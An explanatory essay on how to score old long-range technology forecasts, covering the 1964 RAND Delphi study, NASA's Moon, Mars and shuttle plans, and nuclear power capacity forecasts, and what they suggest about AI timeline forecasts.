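# Space-Age Technology Forecasts and What They Teach About AI Timelines

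## What does it mean to score a long-range forecast?

A long-range technology forecast is a prediction, made at least ten years ahead, of when a technical achievement will arrive or how likely it is by a given date. Governments and companies use these forecasts to plan power stations, weapons and research programmes, and they asked for many of them between the 1950s and the 1970s. Space agencies put dates on Moon bases and Mars landings, and expert panels did the same for fusion power and thinking machines. Most of those dates have passed, so anyone can check the forecasts. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now make similar forecasts about achievements that may be decades away.

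A long-range forecast can be checked on the order of events as well as their dates. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) collected dates from 82 experts for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. The space specialists expected a permanent base on the Moon, with ten men staying indefinitely, by 1984. The automation specialists gave even odds that a machine would score above 150 on a standard IQ test by 1990. In 2026 nobody lives on the Moon, and NASA hopes for a permanent human presence there by 2032, according to ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has scored 150 on the Mensa Norway test, as reported in CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. If that score counts despite being one point short, the machine came before the base, the reverse of the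 forecast order.

A reader of the 1964 study might well have concluded that the Moon base would come before the machine, because the experts were surer of it. It is natural to infer that whatever experts are surer of will arrive first, and people still do. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which the researcher Katja Grace asked leading AI scientists when machines would fold laundry, write high school essays and beat humans at the video game Angry Birds. She got 352 replies. Most people who look at such a list care less about the exact years than about what is coming next and what can wait.

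A review of old forecasts can largely leave aside two separate questions: whether that inference works and whether experts get their dates right. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) reviewed the 1964 study for RAND itself. She counted artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the predictions that came true, and control of gravity among the misses. She checked one forecast against its date. The panel had expected 8 billion people by 2100, and the world was already close to that in 2020, with 7.8 billion, about 80 years early. She did not compare the inventions with their forecast dates or examine the order in which they arrived.

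### From one expert's guess to a panel's date

Relative confidence is how much sooner experts expect one thing than another, or how much more probable they think it is by a given year. Measuring it requires milestones, which are stated achievements that happen on a particular date, such as a crewed landing on Mars or a machine folding a basket of laundry. "Progress in robotics" is not a milestone, because nobody could name the year it happened.

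Many old forecasts are too ambiguous to score clearly. Gordon and Helmer's experts put a date on "reliable weather forecasts", and Muehlhauser (2019), who studied old forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* what accuracy score counts as reliable. He finds the same problem in the forecast of a central data store offering "wide access". The growth of the internet made that forecast true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Gordon and Helmer conceded that many of their questions, perhaps a majority, were ambiguous.

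Even if everyone agrees on what a reliable weather forecast is, scoring the prediction requires knowing what its dates mean. Gordon and Helmer asked each expert how probable it was that reliable forecasts would arrive in each of several time intervals, running from the late 1960s to beyond 2013. From the answers they worked out the year by which that expert thought there was a 50% chance they would have arrived. The median date, 1975, is the middle of these years when they are put in order. The quartile range, 1972 to 1988, holds the middle half of them, with a quarter falling before 1972 and a quarter after 1988.

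The quartile range measures how far the experts disagree with each other, not how uncertain they are. If five experts all thought that reliable weather forecasts might come at any time between 1970 and 2020, and all five named 1990 as their even-odds year, the quartile range would be zero years wide, even though each expert's own range spanned 50 years.

Gordon and Helmer gathered their answers through a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the panel's answers, often with the dissenters' reasons, and the experts may then revise their own. The experts don't meet, so they don't defer to the most eminent person in the room. Disagreement usually shrinks over the rounds. For the IQ-test machine, the quartile range went from 1985–2025 in one round to 1984–2000 in the next, while the median date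 moved from 1995 to 1990. Some of the narrowing may be due to persuasion, and some to a change in wording, since the organisers had explained between the rounds that a machine "comprehends" a test if it can respond to printed questions. An outsider also can't tell from convergence whether the panel is right.

### Five invented milestones

A forecaster can be right or wrong about a milestone's date, its probability, and its place in the order, and can be right about one but wrong about another. Suppose a panel in 1970 considered five milestones. The milestones, forecasts and arrival dates in this example are all made up.

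| Milestone | Median date | Panel's probability by the end of 2000 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Undersea hotel | 1980 | 90% | 1996 |
| B. Robot gardener | 1985 | 80% | still open in 2026 |
| C. Pocket translator | 1990 | 70% | 2012 |
| D. Orbiting greenhouse | 2000 | 50% | 2005 |
| E. Artificial liver | 2010 | 30% | 2019 |

The robot gardener is an open milestone. It has not happened yet, so we know only that it will arrive in 2026 or later, if ever.

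The hotel came 16 years late, the translator 22, the greenhouse 5 and the liver 9, an average of 13. That average leaves out the worst miss, the gardener, which still hasn't arrived and is at least 41 years late. Counting it as 41 years late raises the average to nearly 19, and the true figure can only be the same or higher. Scoring old forecasts only on things that eventually happened makes the forecasters look better than they were.

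The probabilities need a different test, which is whether the panel was well calibrated. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 90% likely, about nine in ten of them happen. Five milestones at five different probabilities are too few to check this directly, but one can add the probabilities up. They come to 3.2, so a well-calibrated panel would expect about three of the five to arrive by the end of 2000, and only one did. If the five were independent, a well-calibrated panel would see one or none arrive only about 4% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. If all five had depended on the same budget, a single cut could have delayed them all, and the evidence against the panel would be much weaker. The gardener milestone is still open, but it can be scored because the panel gave a probability for 2000 and the gardener had not arrived by then, whereas a probability for 2040 could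 not be scored yet.

Most old forecasts do not allow even this much, because the forecasters never said how sure they were. Muehlhauser points out that if half of someone's predictions come true, how good that record is depends on whether they claimed 50% or 90% confidence. Gordon and Helmer are a partial exception, because they asked some panels for the year by which an event had a 90% chance of happening as well as the year by which it had a 50% chance. The 90% year was about 1.8 times as far in the future. At that ratio, experts who in 1964 gave a milestone a 50% chance by 1984 would have given it a 90% chance by 2000.

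Order agreement is the share of pairs of milestones that arrived in the order the forecasts implied. Five milestones make ten pairs. The panel put the hotel first, and nothing arrived before it, so AB, AC, AD and AE are right. The panel also put the gardener ahead of the translator, the greenhouse and the liver, but those three have arrived and the gardener has not, so BC, BD and BE are wrong. The translator was due before the greenhouse but came seven years after it, so CD is wrong. CE and DE are right. The panel therefore got six of the ten pairs right, an order agreement of 60%.

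Scoring the order of milestones has the advantage of a built-in baseline, since guessing gets 50% of pairs right on average. Muehlhauser complains that old forecasting exercises seldom allow comparison with a baseline, so nobody can tell a hard forecast from an easy one. A score of 60% is unimpressive, because 49 of the 120 possible orders of the five milestones get six or more of the ten pairs right. Only 5 orders get nine or more, and it would take a score like that before luck began to look like a poor explanation. The ten pairs also provide less evidence than ten independent forecasts would, because they come from only five milestones, and the gardener alone accounts for three of the four mistakes.

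The 50% baseline is too low in one respect, because some milestones can only happen in one order. Gordon and Helmer's list of space milestones includes both a crewed landing on Mars and a permanent base there. Nobody can found the base without landing first, so a panel can order that pair correctly without any forecasting skill. On a list full of such pairs, people who know nothing about rockets will score high on order agreement.

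All four of the gardener's pairs were decidable, although nobody knows when it will arrive, because the other milestone in each pair has already arrived and the gardener must come later. A pair is undecided only when neither of its milestones has arrived. This matters when the same panel is scored at earlier dates. At the end of 2000, only the hotel had been built, so four pairs were decidable, and the panel had all four right. By the end of 2010, the greenhouse existed too, but the gardener, the translator and the liver did not, so BC, BE and CE were undecided. The panel had five of the other seven pairs right, or 71%. Its score fell even though its forecasts never changed, and with different luck it might have risen. An order agreement with many undecided pairs is therefore provisional.

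If a score of 150 is good enough for the IQ-test machine, then the machine has arrived before the Moon base, and the 1964 experts had the order wrong. If the machine needs 151, neither milestone has been reached, and the order can't be scored yet. Loose wording often causes this kind of problem in long-range forecasts.

### Wrong dates, right order

Forecasters can miss every date and still get the order right. If a panel in 1960 expected three milestones in 1970, 1980 and 1990, and each took twice as long as expected, they would arrive in 1980, 2000 and 2020. The dates would be off by ten, twenty and thirty years, but every pair of milestones would be in the right order.

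The reverse can happen when milestones sit close together. Let the panel expect three of them in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and let them arrive in 1991, 1990 and 1989. No date is off by more than two years, which for a forecast made three decades earlier is superb, and every pair is wrong. (Perfect dates do guarantee a perfect order. Nearly perfect dates guarantee nothing of the kind.)

Errors in experts' forecasts change the predicted order of milestones only if they differ from one milestone to another. If experts are too optimistic and underestimate every wait by the same factor, the order still holds. But if a cancelled programme delays one milestone by forty years without affecting the milestones around it, the order changes, as in the gardener example above. So the inaccurate dates in space-age forecasts do not by themselves refute the inference from relative confidence. Good calibration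 would not confirm it either, because a panel that gives every milestone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half of them happen, even though it has not ranked them.

### Plans that look like predictions

Cancelled programmes involve official plans, which resemble forecasts but should be scored as forecasts only with care, because they state what an agency intends to do. On NASA's website, Baird (2026) writes in *Moon Base* that the agency and its partners "will build" the infrastructure for an enduring human presence on the Moon. This is worded as a prediction but expresses an intention, which depends on continued funding and on the next government wanting the same thing.

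Someone predicting when a project will finish has to estimate the odds that its funding lasts. Suppose the engineers are 80% sure of meeting a date if the money lasts, and there is an even chance that it will. The chance of meeting the date is then about 40%, ignoring the small chance of meeting it with less money. Both figures are honest, since the 80% assumes the funding will last and the 40% allows for losing it. An agency has good reason to publish the date that assumes funding, because announcing it may help bring in the money.

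Plans can also differ from median dates by giving the earliest date something could happen. NASA may return astronauts to the lunar surface "in as little as two years", according to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base and land astronauts* (2026). A median date has as much probability before it as after it, so a reader who mistakes the earliest date for the median will expect events too soon.

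Experts confuse schedules with forecasts as easily as newspaper readers do. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the quartile ranges were remarkably narrow for space milestones expected within fifteen years, and attributed this to the "rather firm timetable" that the specialists expected to keep. If that is right, the specialists agreed because they had the same schedule in mind, and their agreement added little evidence beyond the schedule itself.

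The panel on future weapons shows the same slip more clearly, because Gordon and Helmer asked it for three dates: one if work continued at its existing pace, one under a crash programme, and one that allowed for the chance that somebody would order a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the experts thought a crash programme would cut the wait at least in half. When they also had to guess whether anybody would order one, their answers spread out, and precision (the inverse of the quartile range) fell by a median of 30%. For a few weapons the third date was later than the date at the existing pace, which makes no sense if the third question only added a chance of going faster. Gordon and Helmer thought the most likely explanation was that the experts, when giving the first two dates, had tacitly assumed that somebody would decide to build the weapon.

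## Why did official plans for the Moon and Mars miss by decades?

RAND's weapons experts assumed that somebody would give the order to build. NASA, however, assumed in its first long-range plan that nobody would order a crash programme, and its date for sending people to the Moon was too late.

NASA (1959) finished its plan in December of the agency's second year. The plan lists targets from 1960 to a last period headed "Beyond 1970", which has a single entry, "Manned flight to the moon". Apollo 8 took three men round the Moon in December 1968 and Apollo 11 landed two there in July 1969, so the forecast was too late whether or not the entry meant a landing. The planners assumed steady growth in funding, and wrote that more money would speed the programme up and that much less would greatly slow it down.

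Some of the targets came close, and one missed by more than half a century:

| Target in the 1959 plan | Planned | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| First weather satellite | 1960 | 1960 |
| First suborbital flight by an astronaut | 1960 | 1961 |
| First uncrewed reconnaissance of Venus or Mars | 1964 | 1962 |
| First uncrewed controlled landing on the Moon | 1963–64 | 1966 |
| First uncrewed flight round the Moon and back | 1964 | 2022 |
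| First crewed flight to the Moon | beyond 1970 | 1968 |

In the fifth row, the planners put an uncrewed flight around the Moon at least six years before a crewed one, which seems prudent. But NASA was in a hurry during Apollo, and its first round trip to the Moon carried a crew. It did not send an empty capsule around the Moon and back until Artemis I. So even a step that seems bound to come first can be skipped and done later.

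### How Apollo beat the forecast

A year after the plan, President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee estimated a date for the landing itself in its *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960), the work of six men under the chemist Donald Hornig. They thought a landing would probably need a new rocket, the Nova, about six times as heavy as the Saturn that NASA was then developing. To estimate the date and cost, they shifted Saturn's yearly costs seven years later and multiplied them by four for a low estimate and by six for a high one. That gave a landing "about 1975" for $26–38 billion, on top of the $8 billion needed to fly round the Moon. They concluded that crewed trips to Mars were "not yet foreseeable".

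Apollo landed six years before that date and cost less. Time's *Space*, a 1969 article on the price of going to Mars, gives $24 billion for the programme. Money is one reason it landed early. Astronautix's *NASA's Ten-Year Plan presented to Congress* recounts that in 1960 NASA's administrator told the Senate the plan would cost more than $1 billion in a fiscal year. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit, and the next month President Kennedy asked Congress for a landing by the end of the decade. In 1962 he told NASA officials "I'm not that interested in space" and said that beating the Soviets justified the expense. By the middle of the decade the agency was spending almost $6 billion a year.

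The other reason is a design that the six advisers did not list. They considered flying straight to the Moon on a huge rocket, the Nova, with or without a nuclear upper stage, and refuelling or assembling a ship in Earth orbit. In 1962 NASA chose to leave the main ship circling the Moon and send down a small lander, which saved so much weight that nobody had to build the Nova. Together, money and the new design cut the wait, measured from December 1960, from about fifteen years to under nine. That is close to the halving that RAND's panel later expected from a crash programme for weapons.

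NASA's share of federal spending fell almost as fast as it had risen. It was about 0.5% in 1960, peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, and had fallen to 2.3% by 1969, the year of the first landing. By 1975 it was about 1%. It stayed near that level into the early 1990s and is now below half a percent. Congress had begun cutting well before anyone reached the Moon. In the summer of 1967, as the war in Indochina grew more expensive, it took nearly half a billion dollars out of President Johnson's request for NASA. According to *A Robotic and Piloted Planetary Exploration Program for the 1970s* (2022), the cut fell mostly on projects meant to follow Apollo, including planning for crewed flights past Mars and Venus, for which NASA's planners had hoped to get major funding within two years.

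### Three prices for Mars

President Nixon asked the Space Task Group, a committee under his vice-president, Spiro Agnew, what should come after Apollo. In August 1969 Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Moon rocket, gave the committee a detailed plan for Mars. Two ships with nuclear engines, each carrying six people, would leave Earth in November 1981 and reach Mars the following summer. The committee's report to Nixon that September, *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), accepted that a 1981 launch was achievable and concluded that NASA could land people on Mars within fifteen years.

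The report attached a budget to each date. NASA was then spending about $4 billion a year. Under Option I, that would rise to $8–10 billion in 1980, and a crew would leave for Mars in the mid-1980s (Time gave the year as 1983). Under Option II, the budget would stay level for two years, climb to $5.7 billion in 1976 and reach nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s, with a launch to Mars in 1986. Option III was the same plan with the Mars decision deferred, which according to Time meant no landing until after 1990. The committee also considered a programme limited only by technology, but dropped it because it would have cost more than any likely budget.

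Agnew backed the middle course, and *Time* predicted that Nixon would probably accept it, but he accepted none of the options. In 1970 NASA dropped its last planned Moon landings, and in 1973 the government cancelled the nuclear engine that von Braun's ships depended on. By March 1972 NASA was planning for a budget of about $3.4 billion a year in 1971 dollars, according to *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Option II had called for $5.7 billion by 1976.

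The committee had warned against something close to what followed. It wrote that at $2–3 billion a year, crewed flight would have to stop once the leftover Apollo hardware ran out. Spending never fell quite that low, and NASA was building the shuttle in the meantime, but no American flew in space between July 1975 and April 1981.

*The Post-Apollo Space Program*, the Space Task Group's 1969 report, recorded that NASA's spending had dropped by a third in three years and that its workforce, including contractors, had fallen from 420,000 to 190,000. It also noted that public frustration over Soviet successes, which had helped win support for Apollo, had faded. Yet spending rose again in every option it recommended. These were reasonable options to offer a president, but a reader who took 1986 as a median date for a Mars landing was assuming that Congress would reverse cuts it had just spent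 three years making.

### A flight every week

One piece of the 1969 programme survived, the reusable shuttle between the ground and Earth orbit. NASA built it and flew it for thirty years, so it is the best test in this history of whether engineers could forecast their own machines.

In 1970, Max Hunter of the aircraft maker Lockheed expected the space shuttle to fly 95 times a year at about $350,000 a flight, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of how NASA came to build it. The study NASA commissioned to justify the project, *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (1972), was more cautious. Heiss and Morgenstern, of the consulting firm Mathematica, compared the shuttle with single-use rockets over the years 1979 to 1990, assuming either 514 or 624 flights, or 43 or 52 a year. Because the shuttle would be expensive to develop but cheap to fly, it had to fly often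 to be worth building, and they put the break-even point at 25 to 30 flights a year. The savings came mainly from satellites, which a shuttle could bring back for repair and reuse. With those savings included, they judged that a launch could cost up to about $10 million and still be worthwhile.

The projected numbers of shuttle flights came from assumptions about demand. Mathematica's baseline in May 1971 was 736 flights. It justified figures of that size by citing American launch activity in the 1960s, which it converted to 61 shuttle flights a year. By January 1972 the baseline was 514. NASA used 581 in March 1972 and 779 in April 1973. GAO said the number of flights might be more uncertain than the cost of the rockets, and it doubted that the shuttle would save money at all.

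| | Flights a year | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter, 1970 | 95 | $0.35 million |
| Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972 | 43 to 52 | up to $10 million justifiable |
| NASA's promise, early 1970s | 48 | $15 million |
| Record, 1982–2010 | 4.5 | $1.2 billion (2010 dollars) |

The third row comes from the policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr., quoted in Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011). The last row comes from the yearly figures in Pielke's *Space Shuttle Costs* (2011), published as the programme ended. The shuttle's busiest year was 1985, with nine flights, about a third of the break-even rate.

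Comparing the costs in the table directly is unfair to NASA. Its $15 million was the extra cost of one more flight, while the actual figure also includes a share of all the fixed costs. Prices had also risen more than fourfold. GAO's figures allow a fairer comparison. In March 1972 NASA estimated that the whole shuttle programme would cost $43.1 billion to 1990, including $26.8 billion for payloads. That leaves $16.3 billion to develop, buy and fly the shuttle, or $28 million for each of 581 flights. In 2010 dollars, this is roughly $72 billion in all and $125 million a flight. Pielke's average over the life of the programme, including development, is $1.5 billion a flight, twelve times as much.

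His yearly table also shows that by the end of 1990 the United States had flown the shuttle 37 times, about 6% of the planned flights. It had spent about $98 billion on the program in 2010 dollars, a third more than the 1972 estimate implies, so Congress had not withheld the sum that NASA originally asked for.

### The Moon and Mars again

In July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of Apollo 11, President George H. W. Bush proposed the Space Exploration Initiative, a plan to finish a space station, return to the Moon to stay, and then go to Mars. In 1990 he set a goal of landing on Mars by 2019. NASA spent ninety days working out how to carry out the plan and estimated that it would cost around $500 billion over about three decades.

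That is about $17 billion a year, when NASA's entire budget was about $12 billion. Together they would have come to a little over 2% of federal spending, about NASA's share in 1969 and half its share in 1966. In 1989, though, the Soviet Union was retreating, the government was running large deficits, and few in Congress wanted to spend that much on space again. Congress refused nearly all the new money for the initiative in its first full budget, and the Clinton administration dropped the idea. No crew left Earth orbit between 1989 and the end of 2019.

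In 1989, unlike in 1969, NASA had no recent peak to look back on, and it had eight years of experience with the shuttle. It gave a candid cost estimate, which ended the plan. This points to a bias that matters when reading official dates. An agency that publishes a realistic price may lose the programme, so the programmes that go ahead will more often be those whose price was too low.

### Was only the will missing?

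A common defence of the space-age forecasters is that they were right about the technology and wrong only about politics. On this view, the United States could have had a Moon base and a Mars landing before 2000 but chose not to. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson makes a similar argument in Natural History. He recalls a front-page Wall Street Journal report from January 1967 in which most experts thought a Mars landing possible by 1985. He also recalls the rocket engineer Robert Truax's forecast that 50,000 people would be living and working in space by 2000, when the actual number was three. The enthusiasts, he argues, never understood why societies pay for projects on this scale. He names war, greed, and the celebration of royal or religious power as the reasons, and attributes Apollo to war.

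Apollo is good evidence for this view, because once the money came, the engineers beat the date their own side's advisers had given. Budgets also explain well why nobody set out for Mars in 1981 or 1986, since no government ever bought the ships. But it is much harder to defend the claim that the ships would have been ready if a government had bought them.

Political will depends partly on cost, which engineering strongly affects. The 1969 committee expected much of the opposition to crewed flight to fade once the shuttle made it cheaper. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, told Time that a ship back from Mars could refuel and resupply in Earth orbit and set off again. These plans required cheap and frequent flights to orbit, which the shuttle did not provide. Some of the political will was therefore missing because the engineering forecast had failed.

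Crew health was another obstacle. Among the things the committee said had to come before any Mars flight were study of what 500 to 600 days in space would do to the body and mind, and life support reliable enough for such a voyage. At that time nobody had spent more than fourteen days in space. The record today is 437 days, set in 1995 by the Russian physician Valeri Polyakov aboard a station in low orbit, where the Earth's magnetic field gave some protection from radiation and he could have returned home within hours. The science advisers had called radiation shielding and life support serious problems in 1960. Some of these gaps in knowledge could close only as fast as people could live through long flights, and a 1981 departure left twelve years for that.

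In deciding how many shuttles to buy, NASA assumed that it would lose no more than one in the first 1,000 flights. It lost two in the first 131, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, killing all fourteen people aboard. GAO had questioned the assumption in 1973 by comparing the shuttle with other aircraft, though it admitted that none was a close match. Airline and X-15 rocket-plane experience suggested one or two losses over 581 flights, and the record of the F-111, then a new military jet, suggested about twelve. At the shuttle's actual loss rate, 581 flights would have meant about nine losses.

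NASA told GAO that reliability comes from design and can't be gained merely by flying more vehicles. GAO answered that expendable rockets had gone from about 85% reliable to about 95% as launches accumulated. GAO's reasoning from past cases came nearer than NASA's reasoning from designs. Pielke and his colleague Radford Byerly also relied on experience in 1992, when they used eight years of shuttle operations to forecast the next twenty. They predicted a cost of about $800 million a flight, and the actual figure was about $1 billion. They were too optimistic about the flight rate, predicting eight a year when the actual rate was 4.7. Their forecast still missed the cost by only a quarter, while the forecast from engineering plans had missed it by a factor of twelve.

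Budget limits explain some of the shuttle's shortcomings. Heiss and Morgenstern estimated that a fully reusable two-stage shuttle would cost $12.8 billion to develop and equip, and $4.6 million per flight. NASA could not afford it and chose a design that cost about $7.5 billion on the same basis but more per flight. The Columbia accident investigators, in a synopsis carried by Spaceflight Now, called the result a compromise vehicle that never met its original requirements for cost, turnaround or safety. But the forecasters of 1972 and 1973 knew they were making predictions for this compromise design, and they were still wrong by a factor of twelve on cost and by more on the number of flights.

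The will was missing, and more of it would probably have led to an earlier Mars landing, perhaps in the twentieth century. But money alone would have been very unlikely to meet the date of 1981 or 1986, because the plan relied on several vehicles that nobody had built, and the only one NASA later built performed far worse than its designers expected.

The 1969 committee got the dates badly wrong but the order right. It expected the shuttle and a permanent space station to be available in 1977 and a crew to leave for Mars in 1986. The shuttle flew in 1981, the first crew moved into the International Space Station in 2000, and no crew has left for Mars. When one agency is short of money, everything on its list tends to be delayed, and the cheaper and earlier items get through first. The budget cuts did change the order of these milestones relative to those that depended on other funders.

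### The plans in late 2026

NASA has since announced two more plans to return to the Moon. In 2004 President George W. Bush set a goal of landing by 2020, but the Obama administration cancelled that programme in 2010. In 2019 the first Trump administration called for a landing by 2024, under a programme named Artemis. The programme missed that date but continues, and in April 2026 Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to go there since 1972.

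The landing is now due in 2028. Artemis III, once the landing mission, is now a fourteen-day rehearsal flight in Earth orbit with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. NASA is targeting summer 2027 for that flight (*NASA is targeting summer 2027 for Artemis III, a 14-day test flight*, 2026), but as of late October it had not announced a firm launch date (Wall, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026). It also has not picked the lander that will carry people down, and will wait until testing shows which is the obvious choice (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026). A 2028 landing therefore requires the rehearsal to go well and at least one of the two unfinished landers to be ready about a year later. The permanent presence NASA hopes for by 2032 depends on that landing.

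NASA has no funded crewed mission to Mars. For much of the past fifteen years its stated aim was to send people there in the 2030s, and its announcements this autumn have been about lunar landers. A crew that left in 2035 would be 54 years behind von Braun's date.

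## Why did forecasts for nuclear power and fusion miss?

NASA's plans for the Moon and Mars depended on a single customer and ended when Congress stopped paying for them. Nuclear power had many more customers, and by the mid-1970s electricity companies in nineteen countries were running well over a hundred reactors. Even so, official forecasts of the world's nuclear capacity in 2000 were about ten times the actual figure.

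In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". This is the best-known prediction about nuclear power, but it is hard to score because he gave no date, price or number of reactors. The AEC's later forecasts did include numbers.

### Forecasts against outcomes

In 1962 President Kennedy asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to reassess nuclear power. In the covering letter to its report, *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), the AEC told him that reactors would be competitive by 1968 in places where fuel was expensive. The AEC forecast 40 gigawatts (GW) of American nuclear capacity for 1980, equivalent to about 40 large reactors. Actual capacity that year was about 52 GW, so the forecast was roughly a quarter too low.

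Later forecasts for 1980 were worse. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, written by Goodman and Krymm for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists forecasts of 75 GW made in 1964, 145 GW in 1967, a peak of 151 GW in 1971, and 102 GW in 1974. The 1974 forecast was still about double the outcome, although any plant that was going to run in 1980 was already under construction by then. The AEC came closest in 1962 but probably deserves little credit, because it foresaw neither the rush of orders in the late 1960s nor the cancellations of the 1970s, and the two mistakes partly offset each other.

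| Forecast | For | Forecast (GW) | Outcome (GW) | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, AEC, 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 52 | 0.8 |
| United States, made in 1970 | 1980 | 150 | 52 | 2.9 |
| World, IAEA, 1974 | 1990 | 1,350 | 326 | 4 |
| Six EEC countries, made in 1967 | 2000 | 370 | about 90 | 4 |
| United States, AEC, 1974 | 2000 | 850–1,400 | 98 | 9–14 |
| World, IAEA, 1974 | 2000 | 3,600 | about 350 | 10 |

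The outcome for 1990 comes from the IAEA (1991). The figure for 2000 agrees with the 360 GW that Bodanski's nuclear energy textbook (2004) gives for about 2002.

For the fourth row, Muehlhauser quotes a 1967 forecast that "installed power" in the European Economic Community (EEC), then six countries, would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. He counts it among the forecasts precise enough to judge, although the kind of power is not specified. It probably comes from *The Year 2000*, by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, the only 1967 book among the sources that Mullins (2018) searched on Muehlhauser's behalf for *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*.

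The forecast of 3,700 megawatts for the six countries in 1970 must refer to nuclear power. It cannot be their total capacity, because Euratom's *Bulletin of the European Atomic Energy Community* (1967) reports that Italy alone expected to need at least 28,000 megawatts of power stations of all kinds by 1975. The same issue forecasts about 4,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in the six by 1970. The figures in Resources' *Nuclear Energy in Western Europe* also support this reading, since they imply that Western Europe without Britain had about 2,800 megawatts at the end of 1968.

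In 2000 the six countries had roughly 350,000 megawatts of power stations of every kind. A scorer who took "installed power" to mean all electricity would therefore record an error of about 5% on a 33-year forecast that was actually off by a factor of four.

The forecasters gave ranges that were far too narrow. The AEC's highest figure for the United States in 2000 was 1.6 times its lowest, and the actual figure was about a ninth of the lowest. Goodman and Krymm wrote that caution required a probable minimum and a maximum, but they included no case in which things went badly. Their minimum was the "reference" case of 3,600 GW, and their maximum of 5,300 GW assumed that governments would remove every obstacle peculiar to nuclear power. The figure of 4,450 GW that critics often quote is the midpoint of the two.

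The forecasters may well have thought they were being careful. Nuclear capacity had been growing by about 30% a year in the early 1970s, according to a speech published by the IAEA. They forecast growth from an expected 92 GW at the end of 1975 to 3,600 GW in 2000, which is about 16% a year, or half that pace. Actual growth from the same starting point was about 5.5% a year.

### Four points of growth

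The forecasts started from total electricity consumption, which had been growing by 7–8% a year, doubling about every ten years. Goodman and Krymm describe a "firm belief" before 1973 that this growth would continue for the rest of the century. Energy prices had stayed level or fallen after inflation since 1950, and forecasters also assumed they would stay level.

A country with 100 GW of power stations in 1975 would need 100 × 1.07²⁵ = 543 GW in 2000 if demand grew by 7% a year, but 100 × 1.03²⁵ = 209 GW if it grew by 3%. A forecaster who assumed 7% when growth was actually 3% would overestimate total capacity by a factor of 2.6. The error is larger for new plants, the only ones for which utilities can choose reactors. Ignoring the replacement of old plants, the country would need 109 GW of new ones, a quarter of the 443 GW forecast.

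The world as a whole behaved much like this example. Goodman and Krymm expected their 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity to be close to 40% of all generating capacity, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The world had roughly 3,500 GW in 2000, so that total was also about 2.6 times too high. Slower demand therefore accounts for a factor of about four in the nuclear forecast. The remaining factor of two or three came from utilities deciding against reactors or cancelling them.

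French records show how long such an error can take to become obvious. Global Chance, a French association of energy analysts critical of the nuclear industry, reproduces the forecasts of the official commission that advised on reactors. In 1973 the commission forecast electricity consumption of 195 billion kilowatt-hours for 1975. Actual consumption was 181 billion, and an error of 8% would have caused little concern at the time. For 2000 it forecast 750 billion, 74% more than the actual 430 billion.

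### Why utilities stopped buying reactors

The share of new plants that would be nuclear depended on cost, and forecasters expected reactors to get cheaper as builders gained experience. In 1967, Hans Michaelis, Euratom's director for economy, estimated that a new light-water reactor, the standard type, would make electricity for about 0.45 cents per kilowatt-hour. A fossil-fuel plant could match that only if its fuel cost $9 or less per tonne of coal equivalent, and Michaelis thought imported fuel would not fall below $10 in the long run. He concluded that the most advanced reactors due in about 1971 would "definitely" be competitive.

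That is a thin margin against the cheapest fuel he expected. A tonne of coal makes about 3,000 kilowatt-hours, so a dollar a tonne is worth a third of a thousandth of a dollar per kilowatt-hour. Repaying the construction cost made up 2.15 of the 4.5 thousandths, so a reactor that cost about 15% more to build than planned would have lost its advantage over that fuel. The US Energy Department later found that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost on average about three times the original estimate.

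The oil crisis of 1973–74 should have helped nuclear power meet the forecasts. Crude oil quadrupled in price, and Goodman and Krymm calculated that a reactor would now save $70 a year in fuel for each kilowatt of capacity, enough to repay its extra building cost within three or four years. They wrote that, on economic grounds alone, one might assume that nearly every large new plant from 1980 would be nuclear. But they also recognized that reactors need a lot of money before they earn any, and interest rates and inflation were at their peaks. They listed licensing, public attitudes and construction bottlenecks as further constraints, and admitted that they could not yet quantify several of these constraints. Their reference case was still 3,600 GW.

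Higher energy prices also slowed the growth of demand, which hurt nuclear power more than cheap oil had. A utility that had ordered a reactor for 1978 no longer needed it by then, so it could stretch out construction. But it had already borrowed part of the money, and interest built up while the unfinished plant earned nothing. The higher cost made the next reactor harder to justify. New safety rules also added work, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

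By the end of 1975, five of the 21 reactors that American utilities had ordered in 1969 and 1970 had been delayed to 1981 or later, according to *What happened to the nuclear plant program in 1975*, an article in the trade journal Power Engineering. In Britain, Dungeness B, a gas-cooled station ordered in 1965, first supplied electricity in 1983. American utilities eventually cancelled 138 reactors, while 103 remained in service, by Global Chance's count. The IAEA (1989) also blamed slower growth in electricity use for the cancellations and delays in industrial countries.

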